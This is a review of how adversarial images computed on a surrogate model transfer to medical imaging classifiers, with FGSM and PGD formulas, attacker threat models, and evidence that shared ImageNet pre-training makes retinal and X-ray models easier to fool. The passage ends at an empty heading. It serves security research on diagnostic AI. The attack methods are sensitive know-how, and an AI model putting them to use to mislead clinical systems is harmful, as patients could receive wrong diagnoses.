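# ImageNet pre-training and the transfer of adversarial attacks between medical imaging models

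## Transfer attacks and what medical imaging models have in common

A transfer attack fools an image-recognition model that the attacker has no access to. The attacker builds their own model for the same task, finds small changes to an image that make that model go wrong, and then feeds the changed image to the target model. The method matters in medicine because many medical imaging models start from the same free components, which an attacker can download as easily as a hospital can.

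Suppose two hospitals want software to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, but neither has enough labelled photographs to train a network from scratch. Both download the same public network, Inception-v3, with weights (the numbers that training adjusts) already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs. Each hospital then trains its copy further on photographs of its own patients' retinas. An outsider does the same with the 88,702 retinal photographs that the competition site Kaggle put online in 2015, which gives him a third model with the same origin. He can then alter a photograph of a diseased eye until his own model labels it healthy, and try the altered photograph on either hospital's model.

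The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The hospital's model is the target model and the outsider's is the surrogate model. Transferability is the extent to which adversarial examples made on one model also mislead another. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute the changes on the target itself, so he needs no surrogate. An attack without access to the weights is black-box. Transfer attacks are one kind of black-box attack; in another kind, the attacker sends the target many images and learns from its outputs.

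Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, a Dutch-led group, ran the founding experiments on how parts shared between models affect such attacks in medicine. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), published in the journal *Medical Image Analysis* in 2021, they attacked models for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. They did not study forgeries that add signs of disease to a scan or remove them, because convincing ones are hard to make and may take a large set of training images. An adversarial example leaves any signs of disease in place, so a doctor looking at an altered retinal photograph should still see them.

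### How the attacker computes the change

The experiments use two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Bortsova and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), makes the whole change in one step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and f(x; θ) is the prediction of the network f with weights θ. The loss, L, grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε sets the size of the change, so each pixel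 becomes brighter or darker by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss.

Such a small change can matter because it shifts every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, and the effects add up. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all the pixels, and for a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels that sum has 786,432 terms.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which they credit to Madry and colleagues (2017), repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

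$$x_{adv}^{(i+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_x^{\epsilon}\Big\{x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\, y)\big)\Big\}$$

The image after i steps is x⁽ⁱ⁾, and α is the size of one step. The clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value, which limits how visible the change can be, however many steps the attack takes. Bortsova and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01 with ε at 0.02, so a pixel reaches its limit after two steps in the same direction. The remaining steps mostly revise which pixels to raise and which to lower.

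In a white-box attack, f and θ are the target's architecture and weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker replaces them with those of a surrogate, f′ and θ′, and gives the target only the finished image. Neither formula then includes anything about the target, so the attack's success against it depends on how similar the two models are.

Both methods compute a new change for every image. An attacker can also look for a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that misleads a model when added to many different images. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, regard this as the more realistic threat because the attacker does the heavy computation only once.

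The quantity ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Bortsova and colleagues rescaled pixel intensities to run from −1 to 1, tried six budgets from 0.01 to 0.06, and chose 0.02 for their main experiments. The full range is 2, so this is 1% of it, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. (Anyone comparing papers should check the scale first. On intensities from 0 to 1, the same ε of 0.02 would be twice as large a change.)

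They picked 0.02 as the largest budget that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. The change was almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and tissue samples, but visible, if faint, on chest X-rays. The first authors judged this by comparing a subset of altered and original images side by side. This makes differences easier to spot than they would be in a clinic, where nobody has the original, but a few researchers looking at a sample can't replace a trial with radiologists. They also computed a standard index of structural similarity for all the images and again found that the same budget disturbs some kinds of image more than others.

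### Reading an AUC below 0.5

Most of the results are values of the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

An AUC below 0.5 therefore means that the model ranks images worse than chance. At 0, every healthy image scores higher than every diseased one. Ordinary noise that destroys the information in an image only moves the AUC towards 0.5. To get it well below 0.5, the changes have to push diseased images towards "healthy" and healthy ones towards "diseased". FGSM and PGD do this by construction, because they change each image to raise the loss on its correct label.

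Bortsova and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of a perturbation's pattern from the effect of its size. Their retinal models with random starting weights had an average AUC of 0.86 on clean images. FGSM at ε = 0.02, computed on a surrogate, lowered this to 0.44. When they randomly shuffled the same perturbation values among the pixels, which keeps the amount of change but destroys its pattern, the AUC was 0.85. Practically all of the drop in AUC at this ε came from the pattern.

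These figures come from a test in which the attacker altered every image. If that happened in a hospital, an AUC of 0 would be easy to fix, because reversing the model's answers would make them perfect. A real attacker would alter only some images, and the hospital would not know which. The AUC under attack measures how reliably the attack causes errors on altered images, not how the model would perform across a whole clinic. The attack does not change performance on unaltered images, so routine checks on those images would not detect it.

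### Where the weights come from

Every network needs starting values for its weights. With random initialisation, these values are random, and the network learns only from the medical images. A pre-trained model starts with weights from earlier training on another dataset, usually ImageNet. Fine-tuning trains those weights further on the new task. Developers commonly keep the backbone, which turns an image into features, and replace the final part, which sorted photographs into everyday categories, with a new one for the disease in question. The new part can start from random weights, so some of a pre-trained model's weights may not be pre-trained.

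Pre-training on photographs of cars, fruits and animals can help a network analyse images of retinas. *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale* (2024) gives the usual explanation, which is that weights that have converged on one image task can be a better starting point than random ones, even if the network has never processed a medical image. This is partly because the early layers learn to detect edges and textures, which are much the same across all kinds of images. ImageNet pre-training is less suited to CT and MRI scans, which are often three-dimensional volumes, because networks trained on ImageNet take flat images with three colour channels.

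Minagi and colleagues note that fine-tuned medical models are known to stay similar to the original ImageNet networks, and that larger networks change least. This similarity may help explain why attacks transfer between them.

### How many developers use the same parts

Researchers describe starting from ImageNet weights as normal in medical imaging, but there seems to be no recent count of how many studies do so across the field. The existing counts cover single diseases. Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026), in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, write that medical image classification typically relies on transfer from natural-image collections such as ImageNet. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) describes ImageNet weights as the common default for dental X-rays, although weights trained on radiology images are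 also available.

The clearest count comes from *Scoping the Landscape of Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Stage Classification*, a 2025 review that found pre-trained models in 12 of 18 studies (67%). The other six used custom networks. The review describes the pre-trained models as trained on large collections "such as ImageNet", so at most 67% of this small sample used ImageNet itself. A much larger review from August 2026, *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, covers 127 studies that used ordinary photographs of the mouth. It reports that these studies mainly used pre-trained convolutional networks (an older family of image networks that scan an image with small filters), but gives no percentage for pre-training.

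Some medical imaging models are pre-trained on data other than ImageNet. *Exploring Deep Transfer Learning for Medical Image Processing and Analysis* lists a 2018 brain connectivity study whose network was pre-trained on other brain scans. Reviews often don't distinguish ImageNet pre-training from pre-training in general.

Medical imaging models also tend to share architectures, so an attacker who had to guess one would have few likely candidates. ResNet and its variants appeared in five of the Alzheimer's studies and Inception in three, with the rest spread over AlexNet, EfficientNet, VGG, DenseNet and a few others. *Convolutional neural networks for medical imaging in resource-constrained settings*, a September 2026 review of 18 studies, lists mostly the same ones. *Deep Convolutional Backbone Comparison for Automated PET Image Quality Assessment*, a 2024 paper, cites an earlier finding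 that the Inception family was the most used in medical image classification.

Transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks, are slowly becoming more common. In the oral cancer review, convolutional networks appear in 90.6% of the studies and transformers in 19.7%, with some studies combining the two. Most of the studies that use transformers date from 2024 onwards.

A 2026 chest X-ray study, *Application of deep learning methods in the classification of normal and pneumonia*, helps explain why older networks remain in use. It chose VGG16, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and Xception partly because earlier pneumonia studies had used all four so often, which made them good comparators. With a modest number of images, the study also considered ImageNet weights easier to defend than a custom architecture trained from scratch. Both reasons are sensible for a single research group, but when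 every group follows them, the field stays on the same few networks.

### How much of the data is public

Networks can also share development data, the images that a developer uses to train and validate a model. Researchers use the term data parity when the target and surrogate were developed on the same images, and data disparity otherwise. An attacker can achieve parity only if the target's images are public and he guesses which ones they are.

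Guessing is easier because research clusters on a few datasets. Sourget, Akkoç and colleagues (2024), in *[Citation needed] Data usage and citation practices in medical imaging conferences*, searched for 20 public datasets in 4,835 papers from two medical imaging conferences, published from 2013 to 2023. BRATS, a dataset of brain tumour scans, appeared far more often than the others. Two chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and PadChest, were released at the same time, but use of CheXpert grew strongly while PadChest hardly appears. These counts are rough because the researchers picked the 20 datasets by hand and had only the abstract to search for almost half of the papers. Missing citations also make datasets harder to count. In a sample from 2014 to 2018, *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) found that 47 of the 218 papers that used existing public data referred to a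 dataset without properly citing it.

The supply of public images is now much larger, but it is still uneven in the same way. *Project Imaging-X* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets and found many small datasets and a few large hubs, with brain, lung, liver and breast over-represented. Developers of medical foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, now combine many of these datasets.

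Two datasets with different names may still share images. *Dataset Collections* (2026) looked for exact and near duplicates among public three-dimensional scans. It counted the 782 datasets from one brain-imaging archive as a single entry, which left 253 datasets to compare, and found that 107 of them belonged to one linked group. One pair of matching images is enough to link two datasets, and datasets can also be in the group through a chain of others, so any two of them may share few images or none. A developer who believes that an attacker's images differ from his own would still have to check.

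Much medical data remains private, though estimates of the share vary. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) estimates that private datasets made up roughly 65–75% of dataset use in health AI research between 2018 and 2024. *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (2024), a review of models that combine several kinds of patient data, found that only 24% of data sources were private, while 61% were public portals and 15% were other public channels. The first estimate comes from searching papers for the names of well-known public datasets, so it misses obscure ones and probably overstates the private share. The second covers a field where the availability of public data largely determines which models people build. Neither estimate is specific to imaging, but together they rule out the possibility that everyone trains on the same public datasets.

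### What is inside authorised devices

All of these figures describe research papers, but hospitals mostly buy products, about which there is little information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,247 devices with AI by July 2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). By 5 December 2025 it had authorised 1,059 in radiology alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

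The FDA publishes a summary for most of these devices. In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (2026), Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed the public records of 1,016 of them. Of these, 55.8% explicitly mentioned machine learning, deep learning or convolutional networks, 28.6% used only basic AI terms, and 15.6% had no AI-specific detail. Even a record that mentions deep learning may not identify the model's architecture or the source of its initial weights, and the review doesn't count how many records do. According to the review, many manufacturers withhold such details as intellectual property.

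Product documents outside the FDA's files don't give much more detail. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 commercial products and found a summary of the machine-learning method for seven. The makers of seven products, possibly including some of the same ones, had published no information about the training data.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of authorised devices contains ImageNet weights. The share is probably not small, given how engineers in the field learn to build these models. But a company with a large private archive has less need for ImageNet weights than a university group with a few thousand scans, and Bortsova and colleagues point out that deployed systems may use larger amounts of private data. Extending the findings from research models to hospital products is an inference that published evidence cannot yet confirm.

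### The attacker in the experiments

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Bortsova and colleagues assume an attacker who wants any wrong answer, which makes the attack untargeted. The attacker is most plausibly someone with a financial stake in a diagnosis. Most of the medical transfer experiments broadly follow this threat model. With only two possible answers, as in the retinopathy case, the only wrong answer is the opposite of the right one. The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks matters more for chest X-rays, where a model may report on fourteen conditions and a targeted attacker would want a particular one.

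The attacker can alter images only when the target model is in use, not in its training data, and the changes must be subtle to the human eye. The attacker never has the target's weights. Knowledge of the target's architecture, starting weights and development data varies between experiments to show how much each piece of information helps the attacker.

The attacker also cannot query the target model, so he sees none of its outputs before the attack. A real attacker with a login to the system might do better. In other respects, the set-up makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. The altered pixels go straight into the network, with no scanner software or file compression to blur the pattern, and the formulas take the correct label y as given, so the attacker has to know what the image shows or rely on his surrogate model's prediction.

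## What the transfer experiments on medical images found

Researchers had tried transfer attacks on medical models before 2020, but Bortsova and colleagues knew of no study, medical or otherwise, that compared pairs of pre-trained models with pairs of randomly initialised ones. They expected attacks to transfer better between pre-trained models, because both would keep some of what they had learned from ImageNet and would therefore be more similar. In their experiment, published in 2021, this was true for retinal photographs and chest X-rays, but for microscope images of lymph nodes, attacks transferred better between randomly initialised models.

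### Datasets and networks

The retinal models learned from the 88,702 Kaggle photographs to detect referable diabetic retinopathy, defined here as stages 2 to 4 of the disease. The chest models used ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays, and scored each image for 14 conditions and for "no finding", so their AUC is an average over classes. The pathology models used PatchCamelyon, a set of 327,680 small patches cut from slides of lymph-node tissue, and classified each patch by whether its centre contained breast cancer that had spread.

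The researchers set aside between 10% and 20% of each dataset as a test set. They split the rest in half by patient and used only one half in these experiments, which came to about 39,000 photographs, 44,000 X-rays or 147,000 patches, depending on the dataset. They trained both the target and the surrogate on that half, a condition called data parity, which favors the attacker.

The researchers chose two convolutional architectures that had already done well on medical images, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. For each dataset they trained eight networks, with two pre-trained and two randomly initialised copies of each architecture. They needed two copies because an attacker who uses the same training procedure as the target still ends up with different weights. The two pre-trained copies of an architecture started from the same ImageNet weights, while the two random copies started from different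 random values.

### The budget and the shuffled noise

Bortsova and colleagues chose the perturbation budget, ε = 0.02, before comparing starting weights, using only randomly initialised models. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.02 made the attacks noticeably stronger. Under FGSM, for instance, the AUC of the lymph-node models fell from 0.70 to 0.56. Beyond 0.02, the attacks mostly grew stronger but also became easier to see.

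The table shows the results at the chosen budget and at the largest one, next to the control with shuffled noise.

| Images | Attack | Clean AUC | Attack, ε = 0.02 | Shuffled, ε = 0.02 | Attack, ε = 0.06 | Shuffled, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | FGSM | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Retinal photographs | PGD | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | FGSM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
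| Chest X-rays | PGD | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Lymph-node patches | FGSM | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Lymph-node patches | PGD | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

At a budget of 0.02, shuffled noise barely reduces the models' performance on any of the three kinds of image. But at 0.06, shuffled FGSM noise alone lowers the AUC on retinal photographs from 0.86 to 0.73. Researchers who used a large budget without a shuffled-noise control would attribute to the attack damage that any noise of that size would do.

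Measured by structural similarity, FGSM at 0.02 changed retinal photographs the most, but the researchers found the changes easiest to see by eye on X-rays. The structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, was 0.92 for retinal photographs, 0.95 for X-rays and 0.99 for lymph-node patches.

They write that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without access to the weights, since the changes to the images became visible before the attacks became strong. Because they tuned ε on random models, this is true of the models in the table above but not of the pre-trained retinal models.

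### The AUCs under attack

The next table gives the main result. Each figure measured under attack averages four numbers, from FGSM and PGD attacks on one Inception-v3 target and one DenseNet-121 target, all at ε = 0.02. "Different" means an Inception-v3 surrogate attacked a DenseNet-121 target or the reverse.

| Architectures | Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node patches |
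|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
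| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The most striking result is for retinal photographs. A pre-trained model's AUC falls from 0.94 on clean photographs to 0.00 after an attack built with a similar surrogate model, though the alterations are almost invisible. The attacked model rates nearly every healthy eye as more likely to be diseased than every diseased one. When both models are randomly initialized, the same attack leaves an AUC of 0.44, which makes the model useless on those images but is far from a complete reversal.

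A target whose architecture differs from that of the attacker's model resists the attack better, but pre-training still makes it more vulnerable. Pre-trained retinal pairs with different architectures reach 0.24, well below the 0.44 of randomly initialized pairs that share an architecture. In this dataset, knowing that the target started from ImageNet is therefore more useful to an attacker than knowing its architecture. On X-rays the two are about equally useful (0.50 against 0.48). Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 can't start from the same weights because their layers don't match, so they have only ImageNet pre-training in common.

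On lymph-node patches, pairs of randomly initialized models are easier to attack than pre-trained pairs (0.41 versus 0.61) when both models have the same architecture. The gap shrinks when the architectures differ (0.71 versus 0.75).

Bortsova and colleagues put the difference on retinal photographs and X-rays at 20–50%. This matches the table if each figure is divided by the target's clean AUC, which was higher for the pre-trained models. Without this adjustment, the differences in AUC range from 0.14 to 0.44.

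### What the mismatched pairs add

The results for targets and surrogates with different initializations help rule out simpler explanations, such as that fine-tuned ImageNet networks are fragile and any disturbance of this size breaks them. The shuffled-noise control can't settle this, because it covered only randomly initialized models. But FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε whichever surrogate computes the pattern, so an attack from a mismatched surrogate also serves as a control. In the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues, FGSM lowered the pre-trained Inception-v3 retinal model's score from 0.95 to 0.00 when the surrogate was also a pre-trained Inception-v3, to 0.69 when it was a randomly initialized Inception-v3, and to 0.86 when it was a randomly initialized DenseNet-121.

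The attack gains most when the surrogate and target models match. Against randomly initialized retinal targets with the same architecture, pre-trained surrogates do worse than randomly initialized ones (0.63 against 0.44). Their advantage against other targets therefore can't be explained only by their being better models of the disease, since that would make them the better choice against every target.

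The mismatched rows make the reversal for lymph-node patches less surprising. An attacker who faces a pre-trained target of the same architecture still does better with a pre-trained surrogate (0.61) than with a randomly initialized one (0.71). Unlike in the other two datasets, though, attacks transfer even better between two randomly initialized models than between two pre-trained ones. In all three datasets, an attacker with the right architecture gains from matching the target's type of starting weights. If the attacker does match them, the safer type for the developer is different for lymph-node patches than for the other two datasets.

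When the surrogate and target have different architectures, matching their starting weights makes little difference outside the retinal dataset. Randomly initialized X-ray targets score 0.64 when attacked using randomly initialized surrogates and 0.65 using pre-trained ones. Pre-trained lymph-node targets score 0.75 with either kind of surrogate.

### How consistent the effect is

The results that Bortsova and colleagues list allow eight like-for-like comparisons per dataset, one for each combination of target architecture, surrogate architecture and attack. Pre-trained pairs have the lower AUC in all eight comparisons for retinal photographs, by 0.20 to 0.53, and in all eight for X-rays, by 0.07 to 0.26. For lymph-node patches, pre-trained pairs have the higher AUC in seven comparisons and tie at 0.71 in the eighth, PGD from Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121.

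The effect has the same direction in all eight comparisons, but counting eight overstates the evidence, because FGSM and PGD attack the same four pairs of networks and those pairs share some of their networks. The results show that the direction of the effect does not depend on which of the two attacks or architectures is used. The tables have no error bars, so readers can't tell how much the numbers would change if all the networks were retrained.

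On X-rays, pre-trained targets look more vulnerable than randomly initialized ones even when the attacker's surrogate is randomly initialized and has a different architecture, with an average AUC of 0.59 against 0.64. The whole gap comes from the DenseNet-121 targets, where the pre-trained model's AUC is 0.53 and 0.58 under the two attacks and the random one's is 0.66 and 0.70. The two Inception-v3 targets hardly differ (0.61 and 0.63 against 0.60 and 0.61). With one network in each role, it is impossible to say whether the gap is a property of DenseNet-121 or an accident of one training run.

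### Does the effect follow the benefit of pre-training?

Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pre-training seemed to help attacks more where it improved clean performance more. Clean AUC rose by 0.08 on retinal photographs and 0.03 on X-rays, and did not change on lymph-node patches. The advantage that pre-training gave the attacker, measured between models of the same architecture, was 0.44, 0.17 and −0.20, respectively. They suggest that networks retain more of their ImageNet pre-training when they benefit more from it.

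This idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three datasets, and two unrelated quantities would put three datasets in the same order one time in six. If the idea is right, a developer could estimate the added risk from a comparison they might run anyway.

The datasets also differ in too many other ways for the experiment to show which difference matters. The number of training images fits the results just as well, since the attacker's advantage shrinks as that number grows from 39,030 photographs to 43,657 X-rays to 147,456 patches. Training on more medical images may move a network further from its starting weights, which would reduce both the benefit and the vulnerability. The reduction may also come from the images themselves, since a patch of stained tissue looks very different from a photograph of an eye.

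The results for single architectures also fit the idea less well than the averages do. For Inception-v3, pre-training improved the clean AUC by about 0.01 on both X-rays and lymph-node patches. But with an Inception-v3 surrogate, the X-ray model was easier to attack with pre-training than without it, by 0.09, while the lymph-node model was harder to attack, by 0.24. In another experiment by the same group, with much smaller training sets, pre-trained pairs were slightly easier to attack on lymph-node patches too, although pre-training still did not improve clean performance there.

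So the observation is worth testing on more datasets, but a developer shouldn't treat a small gain from pre-training as evidence that ImageNet weights are safe to use.

### How far the experiment reaches

Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 date from 2016 and 2017 but remain common in medical research, so the result still applies to many models. It does not directly cover transformers or networks pre-trained in other ways. Both models are convolutional, so even the "different" rows compare related architectures.

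Each average under attack comes from only two targets. Retraining is unlikely to close a gap as wide as the retinal one, between 0.00 and 0.44, but it could more easily change the lymph-node reversal with different architectures, where the effect is only 0.04.

The target and surrogate models were also trained on exactly the same images. The figures therefore overstate the risk to a hospital model built on private scans, since the same group found that attacks generally weaken when the surrogate is trained on images from other patients.

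The main comparison used only one budget, ε = 0.02, so it does not show how small the change to the image could be. At that budget, the pre-trained retinal pairs with the same architecture had already reached the bottom of the scale, and a smaller, even less visible change might have been nearly enough.

### A comparison of seven architectures in 2026

Later work covers newer networks. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (April 2026), Curl, Ampomah and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) and three transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin). They used seven attack methods, five budgets and four public datasets of tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays, for 3,500 combinations in all. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of images that the target misclassifies after the attack.

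When the surrogate and target were different convolutional networks, the average success rate for each pair was between 72.0% and 82.4%. ResNet50 was the hardest target and Inception-v3 the easiest. For every pair of transformers, the average success rate was between 91.1% and 93.4%. Curl and colleagues conclude that someone with access to one transformer can attack other transformers with over 91% success, and they call this significant for medical systems.

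The figures do not support that conclusion. None of these networks had learned to diagnose anything, so the attacks had no correct diagnoses to change. The researchers ran all seven with their ImageNet weights and no fine-tuning. Such a network either keeps its original output layer and can only identify things like dogs and teapots, or has a new, untrained output layer that gives arbitrary answers. The researchers do not say which of the two they used.

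The success rate also needs a baseline. If it counts every wrong answer after the attack, it includes images that the model already got wrong before the attack. A model guessing at random would be wrong 89% of the time on the nine tissue classes, 86% on the seven kinds of skin lesion, and 80% on the five grades of retinal disease. These error rates are close to the reported success rates, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on unaltered images, which would show how many errors the attacks added.

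One of its own findings also suggests this. When the perturbation budget rose sixteenfold, from a nearly invisible change to an obvious one, the success rate between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Curl and colleagues read this as a sign that an attack's success depends little on the size of the perturbation. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, trained models usually got steadily worse as the budget grew. The success rate would stay nearly flat if most of the "successes" were errors that the model made anyway. That would also explain the 100% success rate that Curl and colleagues report for transformers on chest X-rays, even for attacks from a different model.

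An ensemble attack, which combines the gradients of several surrogate models, reached 92.3% in the black-box setting, while the six other methods scored between 80.5% and 81.4%. But according to the paper, the ensemble uses all the surrogates in a family, and those same models are also the targets. Unless the researchers left the target out each time, the attack had access to the target's own gradients, which would explain why it did almost as well in the black-box setting as in the white-box setting (93.4%).

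The transformers may still be more alike than the convolutional networks, but the study can't establish this because the transformers may also have been wrong more often to begin with. The study also had no randomly initialised networks for comparison, and it tested transfer only within each family.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026) reports a small test of attacks between model families on malaria microscopy images. The attacker knows the clinical dataset but not the target's architecture, and computes PGD attacks on MobileNetV3, a compact convolutional network. At ε = 0.03, these attacks reduce MobileNetV3's accuracy to 0%. The target, a small Swin transformer, still classifies 82% of images correctly at ε = 0.1, and a version with its weights stored at lower precision classifies 81% correctly. The models had learned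 the medical task, and the attack barely transferred between families. Because the test used only one surrogate and didn't compare starting weights, it can't show whether pre-training affected the result.

### The 2024 study of COVID-19 classifiers

Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, did fine-tune their networks. They trained pre-trained ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0 models on 5,259 chest X-rays, half from patients with COVID-19 and half normal. They then computed attacks on ResNet50 and tested them on both networks. The table gives the accuracy under attack. Chance is 50%, since the two classes are balanced.

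| Attack computed on ResNet50 | Model attacked | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ResNet50 itself | 91.6% | 68.4% | 50.6% |
| FGSM | EfficientNet-B0 | 79.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| PGD | ResNet50 itself | 96.1% | 84.7% | 55.2% |
| PGD | EfficientNet-B0 | 95.0% | 50.9% | 50.0% |

The attacks appear to transfer strongly between two pre-trained models with different architectures. They hurt EfficientNet-B0 even more than the surrogate network whose gradients produced them, though an attack normally does the most damage to its surrogate. Akhtom and colleagues attribute this to EfficientNet-B0's architecture, which they consider more sensitive. That may be part of the reason, but the counts behind the percentages suggest a simpler explanation.

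Both attacks should push COVID images towards "normal" as well as normal images towards "COVID". At every budget, EfficientNet-B0's only errors were normal images labelled as COVID. From ε = 0.05 upwards it labelled every image as COVID, which automatically gives 50% accuracy. ResNet50 shows the same pattern under FGSM, missing fewer COVID images as the attack grew stronger (50 at ε = 0.01, two at 0.05 and none at 0.1). The networks seem to label any grainy X-ray as COVID. The study has no control using shuffled noise of the same size, which would have shown whether this was happening.

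Another warning sign in the white-box results is that PGD is weaker than the one-step FGSM at every budget. PGD should be the stronger attack against its own surrogate, and Bortsova and colleagues list this among the standard checks that an attack is working correctly. The model's weights are fixed during an attack, which rules out Akhtom and colleagues' suggestion that PGD's small steps give the model room to adapt. The PGD figures also come from different numbers of images (3,315, 2,220 and 5,259), which makes it hard to compare budgets.

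The researchers also attacked an EfficientNet-B0 that they had fine-tuned on pneumonia instead. It classified none of the COVID images as diseased at any budget, which they take as a sign of vulnerability. But the model had never learned to recognise COVID-19, and the paper doesn't report any model's accuracy on unaltered images, so we can't tell whether this one would have classified any of them as diseased before the attack. The paper also doesn't describe a separate test set. At the largest budget, the attacked images total 5,259, exactly the number the paper lists for training.

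The study included no randomly initialised networks, so it would be of limited use for judging the effect of starting weights even if its attacks were sound.

### The missing replication

No published medical study seems to have repeated the comparison between pre-trained and randomly initialised pairs. This is surprising, because Bortsova and colleagues made their code and all their trained models public, and a useful replication would need only more training runs and a few newer architectures. In the closest medical experiment, Minagi and colleagues found that universal perturbations made from natural images work less well on a randomly initialised Inception-v3, but they varied only the target model's initialisation, not that of both models in the pair.

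The closest match outside medicine is *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020), which trained pairs of networks on different datasets, either independently or from shared weights. In one set-up, both networks start from a third network trained on a shrunken version of ImageNet, and each then trains further on its own collection of small photographs in the same ten categories. This reproduces the two-hospital situation on a small scale. Adversarial examples made with FGSM on one network transferred better to the other when the two shared a starting point than when they had trained independently.

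They measured this with a ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{a_b - a_w}{a_w}$$

Here a_w is the target's accuracy under a white-box attack and a_b its accuracy under the transfer attack. A γ near zero means that the attacker loses little by working without the target's weights. Zhang and colleagues chose a ratio because fine-tuned models resisted white-box FGSM better, so comparing raw accuracies seemed unfair. The drawback is that γ can fall even when the transfer attack causes no more mistakes. Suppose a white-box attack leaves 20% accuracy and a transfer attack leaves 30%, so that γ is 0.5. If fine-tuning raises the first figure to 25% and doesn't change the second, γ drops to 0.2 and the attack counts as more transferable. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore supports the idea that shared weights make models more alike, but is weaker evidence that shared weights make a given model less safe.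 It also comes from digits and photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, which are very different from chest X-rays.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested the expectation that pre-trained surrogates would do better against computer-vision platforms in real use, and the results were mixed. For object recognition, pre-trained surrogates did worse in untargeted attacks and better in targeted ones. For classifying faces as male or female, they did better in both directions. Retinopathy detection also has two classes, so the face task is probably the closer comparison. But the study varied only the surrogate's starting weights, and in the medical experiment a pre-trained surrogate was most effective when the target was also pre-trained.

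## Three views of the risk and what to do about it

Developers have to choose starting weights now, based mainly on one experiment, and researchers give them conflicting advice. Some would avoid shared parts in systems that people have a reason to cheat. Others would keep the pre-trained weights for their accuracy and protect the model in other ways. A third group thinks transfer attacks work only under special conditions and that other researchers have exaggerated the danger. These views overlap, and Bortsova and colleagues provide evidence for all three.

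### Who would want to fool a medical model

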